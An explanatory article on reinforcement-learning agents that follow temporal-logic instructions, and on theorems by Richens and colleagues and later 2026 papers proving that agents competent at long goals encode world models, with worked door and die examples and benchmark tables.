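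Having a single sub-goal also lets GenZ-LTL simplify the robot's sensor readings. When the robot must reach green and avoid blue and yellow, the colours themselves no longer matter, so GenZ-LTL merges the readings into two sets, one for the distance to what the robot should reach and one for the distance to what it should avoid. GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a hard constraint, whereas DeepLTL weighs a penalty against a reward. If a sub-goal takes too long, the agent tries an alternative. In one test, the robot could satisfy its instruction either by standing in blue and green at once or by reaching magenta, but the blue and green zones did not overlap. The competing methods tended to get stuck on the impossible option, while GenZ-LTL switched to magenta.

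Guo and colleagues found higher success rates than DeepLTL's on both short and long ZoneEnv instructions:

| ZoneEnv instructions | GenZ-LTL success | DeepLTL success | GenZ-LTL steps | DeepLTL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 99% | 91% | 255 | 220 |
| Longer | 98% | 87% | 409 | 505 |

DeepLTL was quicker on the shorter instructions, whose lists resembled those it was trained on. GenZ-LTL also kept a high success rate on chains of up to 12 sub-goals. Guo and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from the number of combinations of things to reach and avoid, and much less from the structure of the instruction. They describe their method as myopic because it ignores later sub-goals, though it can handle more than just the next step. They acknowledge that pursuing sub-goals greedily can miss a solution that exists.

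Their results do not show how often that happens, because ordinary ZoneEnv tasks hardly test it. Unlike in the lamp errand, with its one-way door, the robot can usually drive from any zone to any other, so going to blue rarely prevents it from reaching green afterwards.

### Tests with a one-way door

*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) rebuilt six LTL methods in a single code base, so that differences in software would not affect the comparison, and trained each one 10 times. Two of its tests contain the equivalent of a one-way door.

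In the simpler test, the agent's first move puts it on one of two conveyor belts, which it cannot leave. Every sub-goal except the last lies along both belts, and the last is in a room at the end of only one. With more than one sub-goal, GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, the same rate an agent would get by always taking the same belt. The methods that gave the policy the full task generally kept high success rates even with 32 sub-goals.

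GCRL-LTL fails even though it uses learned values to choose a complete list of sub-goals for the whole task. Its policy receives only the first sub-goal, and since both belts lead there, the policy has no basis for choosing the correct belt.

The other test comes from *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called StructLTL. StructLTL's policy receives the list as a series of logical formulas and uses an attention mechanism to take later ones into account. The test is a variant of ZoneEnv in which entering a purple zone removes every green zone for the rest of the episode, so the robot must avoid purple zones whenever it will need a green one later. The table shows the success rates in *Jaxolotl* beside those for ordinary ZoneEnv tasks.

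| Method | What the policy receives | Ordinary tasks | Purple removes green |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | Current sub-goal | 100% | 70.0% |
| GCRL-LTL | Current sub-goal | 93% | 66.9% |
| DeepLTL | Whole list | 92% | 83.6% |
| StructLTL | Whole list | 95% | 92.7% |
| SemLTL | Full task | 83% | 67.5% |
| LTL2Action | Full task | 43% | 44.2% |

GenZ-LTL drops from first place to third. SemLTL does no better than the one-sub-goal methods, although its policy has all the information it needs. Information about what comes later helps only if the policy has been trained to use it.

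Results from Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate also support Guo and colleagues' concern about combinations. When they increased the number of different zones for a simulated robot arm, every method performed worse except GenZ-LTL with its merged sensor readings. The performance of StructLTL, the strongest of the general methods, fell sharply when there were more than nine different zones. But somebody has to design GenZ-LTL's merging by hand, and it does not work in every environment. Without such help, none of the six methods had both foresight and the ability to handle many kinds of zone.

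### Foresight without simulation

The successful policies take later goals into account without predicting future states when they act. The two-goal car's network receives a position, a heading and two waypoints, and outputs a steering command. The car turns early because, in training, early turns led to a second reward and late ones to a wall. When an instruction allows several lists, DeepLTL compares them by looking up one learned number for each, as the stored-value robot did for its two lamps.

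These agents therefore fall between local and global planning. The next sub-goal affects how they pursue the current one, so they do not plan locally, but they never work out where an action leads, so they do not plan globally either. Any agent that has to reach all the hallway's corridors needs knowledge of consequences. The two-goal car has some of that knowledge but does not use it to simulate outcomes.

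Like the stored-value robot, the car relies on the world staying as it was in training. It observes its own position and heading but not the walls, so it would have to be retrained if a wall moved. The ZoneEnv robots sense the zones and can cope with new layouts, but not with new rules. If purple zones began to remove yellow zones instead of green ones, a robot trained under the old rule would still avoid purple zones on its way to green and drive through them on its way to yellow.

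## The proof that agents able to choose between long goals contain a world model

The two-goal car and the ZoneEnv robots learned something about the consequences of their actions in training, but their success rates do not show how much. The theorem by Richens and colleagues sets a lower limit on what an agent knows if it is competent at a broad class of goals. Their proof is a procedure that computes the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, for every agent and environment that meet their assumptions.

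Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a world model and a policy. The procedure of Richens and colleagues addresses the remaining problem, inferring the world model from a policy and its goals.

### The assumptions

The environment is a *controlled Markov process*, which is a Markov decision process without the rewards. Richens and colleagues assume that:

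- there are finitely many states and at least two actions
- the transition probabilities never change
- some sequence of actions can take the agent from any state to any other
- the agent observes the full state
- the agent is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

Every state in this world can always be reached, so there are no permanent traps like the one-way door in the lamp errand. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act randomly or see only part of the state.

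Each sub-goal consists of a set of acceptable states or actions and one of three time operators. The agent must satisfy a *Now* sub-goal at the current step, a *Next* sub-goal one step later, and an *Eventually* sub-goal at any time. A cleaning robot might have the sequence "eventually be in the kitchen, then next turn on the dishwasher".

In such a sequence, the robot gets only one attempt at the dishwasher. If it enters the kitchen and does something else at the next step, it fails the whole goal. Without this rule, a robot could repeat any step until it succeeded, however little it knew.

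### Theorem 1

Suppose an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal up to depth n, including either-or goals. Let p be the true probability of some transition and p̂ the estimate that the procedure computes from the agent's policy. Theorem 1 guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n above 1. For an agent that always does as well as possible (δ = 0) and a transition with p = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1 at depth 51, and at most √(0.5/5000) = 0.01 at depth 5001. Ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times the depth.

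The result applies even to weak agents. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), the error bound of 0.1 still holds at depth 501. For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the depth grows, as long as the agent stays within that δ.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. With p = 0.01, δ = 0 and depth 51, the error bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, needs to model only the more common transitions.

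### How an agent's choices reveal a probability

The blog post *Turns out general agents contain world models* introduces the idea with a bet on a ten-sided die. A player can bet that the die will land on 1, which pays $50, or that it will land on any other number, which pays $y. The player bets on 1 when y is low and switches to the other bet when y is high. If the player switches at y = 10, the two bets look equally good at that point. Then 50p = 10(1 − p), so the player is acting as if p, the chance of a 1, were about 0.17. The true chance is 0.1, and a player who knew it would switch at about $5.56.

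Richens and colleagues vary a number of successes instead of a payout. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut again. The robot receives an either-or goal with a threshold k:

- turn left now, then push the door ten times and have it open *at most k* times, or
- turn right now, then push the door ten times and have it open *more than k* times.

The turn does not affect the door and only commits the robot to one of the two outcomes. Neither direction puts the robot at a disadvantage, since it can always get back to the door eventually. After the turn, its only useful decisions are about how to return to the door between pushes. The chance of each outcome therefore follows the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries.

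| Threshold k | At most k openings in 10 | More than k openings in 10 | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Turn right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Turn right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Turn left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Turn left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 7, which is the median number of openings. Had the door opened on only 40% of pushes, the robot would have switched at 4. The full procedure is:

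1. Choose a state s, an action a and a possible next state s′, and a number of tries.
2. Give the policy the either-or goal with k = 0 and record its first action.
3. Raise k by one at a time until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k". Call this value k*.
4. Estimate the probability as k* minus a half, divided by the number of tries.
5. Repeat for every combination of s, a and s′.

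The estimate for the door is 6.5/10 = 0.65. Richens and colleagues derive the general error bound using k* divided by the number of tries instead, which gives 0.7. The bound allows an error of 0.14 for ten tries.

The procedure only requires querying the policy for the first action it would take, so the robot never has to push the door. The information about the door must already be in the policy, because the queries don't contain it.

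The goals are simple to describe but large when written out in full. "At most 7 openings in 10" covers 968 sequences of success and failure, and "more than 7" covers the other 56. With 50 tries, the two options cover about 10¹⁵ sequences. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that this class of goals feels unnatural. But the proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition, one for each value of k, so an agent could do very badly on most goals and still reveal the probability.

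### Imperfect agents and longer goals

An agent with a failure rate above zero may sometimes choose the less likely outcome, but only if the shortfall is within its failure rate. Turning right at k = 7 would give the robot a 0.38 chance instead of 0.62, a shortfall of 38%. Turning left at k = 6 would give it 0.35 instead of 0.65, a shortfall of 46%. A robot with a failure rate below 0.38 must therefore switch at exactly 7, just as an optimal robot does. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

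In general, if X is the number of successes, the switching point must satisfy two conditions:

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

When δ = 0, the right-hand side is one half, so k* is a median. As δ grows, the conditions loosen and k* can lie further into the tails of the distribution. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits how far, because it bounds the probability of values far from the mean. For m tries, k* lies within √(mp(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of the mean, mp. Dividing this distance by m bounds the error in the estimate.

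Longer goals reveal more about the agent's model because small errors in the model reduce its chance of success more. Suppose the robot believes that the door opens on 60% of pushes, when the true figure is 70%. With ten pushes, it switches at k = 6 and accepts a 0.35 chance of success when it could have had 0.65. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 is allowed a gap of that size. With 100 pushes, it switches at k = 60 and accepts a chance of about 0.02 when it could have had 0.98. To remain competent at 100 pushes, the robot needs a better estimate.

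### What n counts

In the statement of Theorem 1, n is the goal depth, but in the proof it is the number of tries. Each try uses two sub-goals (get to the door and push it, then obtain the required result), and the initial choice uses one more, so n tries have a depth of 2n + 1. The door example has 10 tries and a depth of 21. Cifuentes also counts tries when setting out the proof.

The difference affects comparisons between papers. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) improves the error bound for agents that are nearly optimal at goals about one particular transition. Its goals offer a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 in n tries, and the value of r at which the agent switches gives a probability estimate of (r + 0.5)/(n + 1). For the door, an optimal robot switches at r = 7, which gives 7.5/11, or about 0.68. When δ = 0, the error is at most 1/(2(n +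 1)), which is about 0.045 for ten tries.

Lu and colleagues call n the goal depth, but their goals have n tries and a depth of 2n + 1. They report bounds of 5.31% from Theorem 1 and 0.67% from their own formula by setting n = 100 in both, which compares depth 100 with depth 201. At depth 201, the bound from Theorem 1 falls to about 3.7%, so Lu and colleagues' bound is still much tighter, but by less than they report. Richens and colleagues also derive a faster rate for nearly optimal agents. For small δ and large n, their error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n, so both methods improve at the same rate for a perfect agent (δ = 0).

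### Agents with one-step goals

Theorem 1 gives no useful guarantee at depth 1, which leaves open whether agents with very short goals need a world model. Theorem 2 settles this for myopic agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal at every goal of the form "the next state must be one of these", knowing its policy does not narrow down any transition probability.

The proof uses the fact that such an agent only needs to know, for each state and each set of target states, which action is most likely to lead to a state in the set. If every action available in a state had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so the agent's policy would be optimal in that world too. The shared probability of any particular outcome could be anything from 0 to 1, so the policy is consistent with every value.

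A myopic agent's choices can still carry information. If a robot that wants a door open always pushes it instead of kicking it, pushing must work at least as often as kicking. This ranks the two probabilities of success but doesn't bound either one.

Harwood and colleagues measure the information in a different kind of policy, which maximises a single reward function over many steps. They assume that every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. Learning which policy is optimal then provides s log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where s is the number of states and m is the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. This holds for any reward function that does not treat all states alike. Under their assumption, worlds in which two actions have identical effects, which are central to the proof of Theorem 2, have probability zero.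 A policy can therefore provide information about typical worlds even when no guarantee holds for every possible world.

### Long lists that reveal nothing

Richens and colleagues write that world models become necessary only for agents with multiple sub-goals and multi-step horizons. Neither theorem shows that every agent able to complete a long list of sub-goals must have a world model. Theorem 2 covers goals that end at the next state, so it does not apply to an agent such as Herbert, which works through many steps in order. Theorem 1 covers agents that are also good at either-or goals and at obtaining particular results on the next step.

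A short derivation, which is not in the paper, fills the gap. It starts with an agent that chooses every action at random and a list containing only "eventually" sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the lamp, then eventually reach the dock".

1. Let N be the number of states. From any state, some sequence of at most N actions has a chance of achieving the first sub-goal, and the random agent has some chance of choosing that sequence.
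2. Let ε be the smallest overall chance of success within N steps, over all possible starting states. Since there are finitely many states, ε is greater than zero.
3. The chance that the agent has still not succeeded after j rounds of N steps is at most (1 − ε)ʲ, which shrinks to zero as j grows. The agent therefore achieves the first sub-goal with probability 1.
4. The same argument applies to every later sub-goal, so the agent completes the whole list with probability 1.

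The random agent has a failure rate of zero on such lists, at any depth, although its policy contains no information about its surroundings. A deterministic agent can also achieve this by trying every possible string of actions infinitely often. Some finite string has a chance of achieving the current sub-goal whatever the starting state, and the agent will keep returning to it until it works.

Competence at these lists is therefore no evidence of a world model. In a world without traps or deadlines, an agent can do local sequential planning without knowing the consequences of its actions, although knowing them makes it much faster. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a row of 20 places, moves one place at a time, and has to reach the other end. An agent that knows the way takes 19 steps, while one that is equally likely to move in either direction, except at the starting end, where it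 can only move forward, takes 361 on average.

A deadline separates good policies from bad ones. With only 19 steps, the random walker must choose correctly 18 times in a row (its first step is forced), which happens about once in 262,000 attempts. Requiring an immediate outcome has a similar effect, because the agent must pick an action that is likely to produce the result at once. An either-or goal can also separate good policies from bad ones if its options have different chances of success. A one-way door, which the assumptions of Richens and colleagues rule out, does the same because persistence no longer guarantees success.

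A single sequence can also contain a choice. In an example from Cifuentes, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places and can move left or right. From either end, a successful move outwards takes it back to the middle. Moves left succeed with one probability and moves right with another, and if a move fails, the agent stays where it is. Its goal is to eventually reach either end and be back in the middle at the next step.

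Suppose that moves to the left succeed 90% of the time and moves to the right 60%. The agent will reach whichever end it heads for, but it then gets only one attempt to return. That attempt succeeds 90% of the time if the agent went left and 60% if it went right. The goal is one sequence of depth 2 with no explicit alternatives, but an optimal agent's direction still shows which kind of move is more reliable. The goal "Touch either lamp, then reach the dock" contains an implicit choice in the same way.

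One such choice shows only which option is better, so finding an actual probability takes several. The procedure in Theorem 1 gives the agent a choice at each of a series of thresholds and obtains the probability from the point where the agent's preference changes.

### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each length of training. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and worked out the best policy for those estimates. The recovery procedure could query the agent's policy but had no access to its estimates.

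This test used a simpler procedure with weaker guarantees. Each option is a single sequence, either an unbroken run of successes or an unbroken run of failures, instead of hundreds of sequences joined by "or". If the door opens on 70% of pushes, the chance of ten openings in a row is about 0.028. The chance of two failures in a row is 0.09 and of three is 0.027, so an optimal agent prefers the run of failures when it requires two and the run of successes when it requires three. The procedure takes the midpoint, 2.5, and solves p¹⁰ = (1 − p)²·⁵, which gives an estimate of about 0.72.

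The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the agents.

| Steps of training | Maximum depth setting 10 | Maximum depth setting 50 | Maximum depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Asking about deeper goals helped only up to a point. Agents trained for 500 steps gave poor answers at any goal depth, probably because their estimates were poor. With more training, the agents could handle deeper goals and the recovered model improved. Richens and colleagues defined each agent's horizon as the greatest goal depth at which its average failure rate stayed within 0.04. The recovered model's average error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth.

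The agents did not meet the conditions of Theorem 1, because at every length of training and every depth they failed some goals completely (δ = 1). The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average, which matters because few real agents are likely to be competent at every goal.

Lu and colleagues argue that such failures are unavoidable for any imperfect agent whose action depends only on its current state and its goal. An agent that does 90% as well as possible on a task does only 0.9⁷, or about 48%, as well as possible on a goal that repeats the task seven times. With enough repetitions, it falls below any fixed standard. Their proof assumes that the agent treats each repetition exactly as it would treat the task alone. Theorem 1 still holds for such an agent, but only at depths where its failure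 rate stays below the chosen δ.

Richens and colleagues built a world model into every agent they tested, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that model-free training produces one.

### The good regulator theorem

The claim that success requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which respond to events in a system to keep its outcomes steady. One of their examples is an airport control tower that responds to snow and emergencies. They measured steadiness by entropy, which is lower when outcomes are less varied, and defined the best regulator as one that minimizes entropy.

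Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same event in the same way. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same event in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by shifting towards the response with the more common outcome, so it would not be one of the best. All of a best regulator's responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. Conant and Ashby call the simplest regulator a model because each event in the system corresponds to a fixed action. They acknowledge that other regulators may be equally successful without being models in this sense, but describe them as unnecessarily complex.

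Richens and colleagues object that this shows only that the regulator is deterministic. It could even take the same action whatever happened. A valve stuck open would count as a model of a water system if open were always the best position, although nobody could use the valve to predict anything. Theorem 1 requires more, because the recovered model has to predict what each action will do.

The essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* makes a similar criticism: a regulator may behave exactly like one that first works out the state of the system and then acts, without actually working out the state. The repaired theorem describes a regulator that receives information in two stages. It must decide what to remember from the first stage before the second stage determines which of many "games" it will play. If the games are varied enough and the regulator has reason to store as little as possible,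 the best regulator must keep everything relevant to any possible game and nothing else. This information is equivalent to a probability for each possible state of the system.

Both the repaired theorem and Theorem 1 depend on a variety of tasks that no single habit could cover. The repaired theorem shows that the regulator must store information about the system's *state*, but it needs the assumption that using memory is penalized. Theorem 1 concerns the *dynamics* and makes no assumption about memory, but it establishes less about what happens inside the agent.

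Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, argue that an observer can describe an agent as if it had a model whenever the agent succeeds at a regulation task. The statistician Leonard Savage had earlier proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules behaves as if they were maximising expected utility according to some set of beliefs, which need not be true. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, recover the actual transition probabilities, within a margin of error, because they assume that the agent succeeds in the actual world. If they assume instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes.

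### Encoded knowledge and used knowledge

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. In the poster for the paper, which they first called *General agents need world models*, they extend this conclusion to artificial general intelligence and write "Agents = World models". They add in the lay summary that there is "no capability without understanding". In the paper itself, they claim only that the policy *encodes* a world model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense.

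The procedure can recover a world model from an agent that uses a lookup table and does no planning. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 tries for each transition, the threshold k has 50 useful values, so a table of 100,000 entries can hold the correct first action for every goal in the main proof. Another 400 entries can hold the action to take in each state to head for each other state. An agent with this table would be optimal at all those goals, and the procedure would recover all 2,000 probabilities to within about 0.07. But the agent would only look up its next action, without ever predicting a future state or comparing two courses of action.

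Richens and colleagues also propose that training on many simple tasks could force an agent to acquire an implicit world model, which could then help it with tasks outside its training. The model would help only if the agent had some way of using it. The information in the table would allow a separate planner to work out good policies for new goals, such as goals with deadlines, but the agent itself could not do so, because its table has no entries for those goals and it cannot combine the entries it has.

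Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table like this covering all of them would soon be impossibly large. A real agent that can pursue all these goals would have to store its knowledge more compactly. It could do so with a transition function and a planner, which makes it more plausible that very general agents use a model. This argument depends on limited memory and is not part of the proof, and it does not show that a planner is the only compact solution.

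The "model-free path" conclusion is therefore only partly right. Model-free training cannot avoid the problem of learning how the world works. If an environment's dynamics cannot be learned well enough, no method can train an agent to be reliably competent at long goals there. Avoiding the difficulty of learning a model is thus no longer a reason to prefer model-free training, though it is a common one. But the theorem does not rule out producing a general agent through model-free training, since the agent may acquire the necessary information without anyone building in a model. There are also still other reasons to avoid explicit models, such as the computation needed to run one before every decision, which the poster lists as a drawback.

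The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities never change, so it does not show how an agent would respond if they did. An agent could encode an accurate model of a building and, like the stored-value robot, keep making the same choices after someone moved a door. Richens and colleagues compare their result with a 2024 proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a *causal* model of its environment. A causal model requires strictly more knowledge than a transition function. Suppose two lights always come on together. A transition function can predict this without showing which light triggers the other. An agent can pursue any goal in the unchanged building without knowing this, but it would need to know it to predict what happens when somebody disconnects one of the lights.

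## How far the proof extends to weaker agents

Theorem 1 applies to agents that are deterministic, observe the full state and are competent at every goal up to some depth. Few real agents meet all three conditions. Several papers from 2026 drop one or more of these conditions and show that weaker agents must still contain a world model, although it may be less accurate or cover only part of the environment.

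### Goals with only two alternatives

An either-or goal in the original proof can join an astronomical number of sequences. Cifuentes proves that goals joining only two are enough.

In the row of five places described above, an optimal agent's choice of direction shows whether p_L, the success rate of moves to the left, is higher than p_R, the rate for moves to the right, but it doesn't show the value of either. An imperfect agent's choice may not even show which is higher. If p_L is 0.9 and p_R is 0.6, going right falls short of the best by a third, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.4 could go either way.

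An agent's choices reveal more when it can choose between one successful move to the right and several successful moves to the left in a row, starting each attempt from the middle. With the same rates, an optimal agent prefers four moves to the left (0.66) to one move to the right (0.6), but prefers one move to the right to five to the left (0.59). Even so, rates of 0.81 and 0.36 would produce the same choices, because squaring both rates never changes which option is more likely to succeed.

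Cifuentes avoids this problem as Richens and colleagues do in their 20-state experiment, by comparing unbroken runs of successes and failures of the *same* move. If the move succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, so there is only one unknown. An optimal agent in the row prefers five failed moves to the right (0.4⁵, about 0.010) over ten successful ones (0.6¹⁰, about 0.006), and ten successful ones over six failed ones (0.4⁶, about 0.004). Both choices are optimal only if p is between about 0.59 and 0.62.

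Cifuentes adds a guarantee that, for an optimal deterministic agent and runs of up to n tries, the error is at most about 2 ln(n + 1)/n. This bound is loose for short runs. For ten tries it is 0.48, although the range in the example is only 0.03 wide. For 10,000 tries it is 0.002, compared with 0.005 from Theorem 1 for p = 0.5.

For imperfect agents, the error still shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n if δ is below one half. Cifuentes imposes this limit mainly to simplify the proof. Each additional success or failure that a goal requires multiplies its probability by a fixed factor. An agent that tolerates a shortfall of nearly half can therefore switch only a few steps too early or late, however long the runs are.

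These goals are simpler to write down, but when the runs are long, they require the agent to choose the better of two almost impossible options. In the original proof, the better option always has at least an even chance of success. By contrast, fifty successful moves in a row at a success rate of 0.6 per move would happen about once in 120 billion attempts. The agent must still choose correctly because its failure rate is measured relative to the best achievable. An agent that learns from reward would hardly ever receive any for either option, so it could choose well only by generalising from shorter runs or by calculating from probabilities it already had.

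### Agents that randomise

Many trained policies choose their actions partly at random, which lets them hedge. For example, the robot must turn left if it expects a stiff door to open at most k times, and right if it expects more. If it tosses a coin to decide, it succeeds half the time whatever k is. Even the best possible agent can succeed at most all the time, so the coin-tossing robot's failure rate on these goals never exceeds one half, although it knows nothing about the door. A deterministic agent cannot hedge, and if it always turned the same way, it would fail completely for some values of k.

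Cifuentes proves that the result holds for randomising agents with δ below one half. When one option is almost certain to succeed, such an agent must choose it more than half the time. The procedure therefore searches for the threshold at which the agent's more probable action changes. The error still shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tries, but the bound is larger. For p = 0.5, δ = 0.4 and 1,000 tries, it is 0.032, compared with 0.020 for a deterministic agent.

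Real agents could meet this condition on δ at moderate depths. Many policy networks output a probability for each action, so an experimenter can read these probabilities directly. For other agents, the experimenter would have to estimate them by repeating each query.

### Competence on average

A single bad failure can make Theorem 1 useless, as it did for the agents that Richens and colleagues tested in their 20-state world. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that the agent's *average* failure rate over the test goals is low, and allows the agent to randomise.

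A low average failure rate is enough to ensure that the average error in an agent's beliefs is also low. For example, a robot that believes a door opens on 60% of pushes, when the true figure is 70%, makes the wrong choice at about a tenth of the thresholds. With many pushes, nearly all of those choices are almost certain to fail, so the robot's average failure rate for that door is close to 0.1, the same as the error in its belief.

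For an average failure rate of δ̄ and n tries, one version of Nayebi's bound on the average error is

1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄,

plus a term of order 1/n. Longer goals shrink the first term but not the second. The guarantee also covers only the average over all transitions, so a model could be accurate for most of them and useless for a few. In return, the assumption about competence is one that real agents could plausibly meet, and an experimenter can check it without testing every possible goal.

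### Competence in one part of the world

Because an average does not show where an agent is competent, Lu and colleagues test single transitions. They start from the argument, described above, that an imperfect agent falls below any fixed standard on goals with enough repetitions. In their lay summary, they write that uniform reliability is impossible in complex environments, but their proof does not depend on the environment being complex.

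Their method, structural certification, uses the choices described above between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n tries:

1. Choose a transition and obtain its true probability, for example from a simulator or a large record of past interactions.
2. Ask the agent to make this choice for each r from 0 to n − 1.
3. Work out which probabilities fit all of the agent's choices, given an allowed failure rate δ.
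4. Certify the transition if the true probability is among them, and calculate the agent's estimate from the point where its preference first switches.

For δ below one half, the error of a certified estimate is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

When δ is small, this bound is of order 1/n plus δ, and more tries shrink only the first term. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound never falls below 0.026, and Theorem 1 gives a tighter one from about 300 tries onwards. The δ term remains because neighbouring counts, such as exactly 70 and exactly 71 successes in 100 tries, are almost equally likely. An agent that tolerates a small shortfall can therefore choose wrongly over a range of counts that grows in proportion to n.

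The larger limitation is that certification requires someone to know the true probability already. We can use it to check an agent's knowledge, but not to learn from the agent how an unfamiliar world works, so it is practical for agents in simulators and much harder to apply elsewhere.

Lu and colleagues tested the method in a 625-state maze, where their agent planned shortest routes with a model built from limited experience. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by near-optimal routes, but it often got stuck in loops on the writing task. As in the 20-state experiment, the researchers had built a model into the agent, so the test shows only that certification can identify the model's accurate parts.

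Certification suits agents that plan globally in one region and locally elsewhere. Suppose a robot knows the ground floor of a building well but only follows signs upstairs. It must choose between two staircases, and it knows that it can reach the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. It doesn't know that it would then reach its destination with probability 0.5 from the top of the first staircase and 0.9 from the top of the second. It takes the first staircase and succeeds 45% of the time, when taking the second would have succeeded 72% of the time. Its predictions about reaching the staircases are correct, but it treats reaching a staircase as a sub-goal in its own right, which is local sequential planning.

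A guarantee that requires competence at every goal would reveal little about this robot, because it fails at goals upstairs. Certification could still show that the robot has accurate information about the ground floor, but not that it simulates routes there.

Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail certification, because the agent may have a poor model or may plan badly with a good one. They also prove that, for goals at which an agent does badly, someone can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent, so no one can tell from the behaviour alone which model is right.

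### Models of useful actions only

An agent may also need to predict the results of only some of its actions. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) study *affordances*, the combinations of state and action where the action does what the agent intends. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot hand beside the block, but not for one across the room. They prove that an agent competent at long tasks using these actions must contain a *partial world model*, which covers only affordances.

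Their proof also tolerates occasional bad failures. The agent's probability of success may be up to ζ below the best achievable, and it may break even that limit on a given task with probability δ. Its answers may then contain stray errors instead of a single clean switch. The procedure deals with this by choosing the switching point that contradicts the fewest answers. With n tries, the probability that the estimate is wrong by φ + ε or more is at most

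ρⁿᵋ/(1 − ρ), where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

With ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 100 tries, the estimate is wrong by more than about 0.105 at most 3% of the time.

The agent must still be deterministic, and the proof assumes that it exceeds its limit independently on each task. Real agents are unlikely to satisfy the second condition. A robot that believes a door opens on 60% of pushes, when the true rate is 70%, will choose wrongly at every threshold from 60 to 69 in 100 tries. Because these errors share a cause, they shift the switching point together, and the procedure cannot filter them out as isolated mistakes.

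Khetarpal and colleagues also tested whether partial models make planning easier. A simulated robot arm had to bring three blocks together, and a language model predicted the results of its actions. When the search considered every action, it found no reward within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first picked out the feasible actions, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in 5 steps. The two searches made a similar number of calls to the language model (40 and 43).

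The saving can be much larger in longer tasks. If a task has one solution of five actions, random search among 50 actions needs about 312 million attempts on average, whereas search among 6 needs about 7,800. But if the shorter list omits a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore propose giving the omitted actions a small probability. The experiment supports the use of partial models in planning, but it does not test the theorem, because the researchers supplied the partial model instead of recovering it from a policy.

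### Agents that cannot observe the full state

Cifuentes also extends the result to partially observed environments, with the same error bound as for randomising agents. This covers even an agent whose observations are always identical. The proof works because the goals it uses refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent's only real decision is its first action, which is a bet on how often the required attempts will succeed. After that, it can move at random and will eventually make all of them.

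The agent can achieve such a goal without knowing it. A trainer with a simulator could check the true state and reward the agent accordingly, but an agent that relied on its own observations might never learn which bets were right. Cifuentes points out that the result no longer holds in general if the goals refer to observations rather than states. If every state looks the same, every policy does equally well at those goals, so the agent's choices provide no information. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the proof, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

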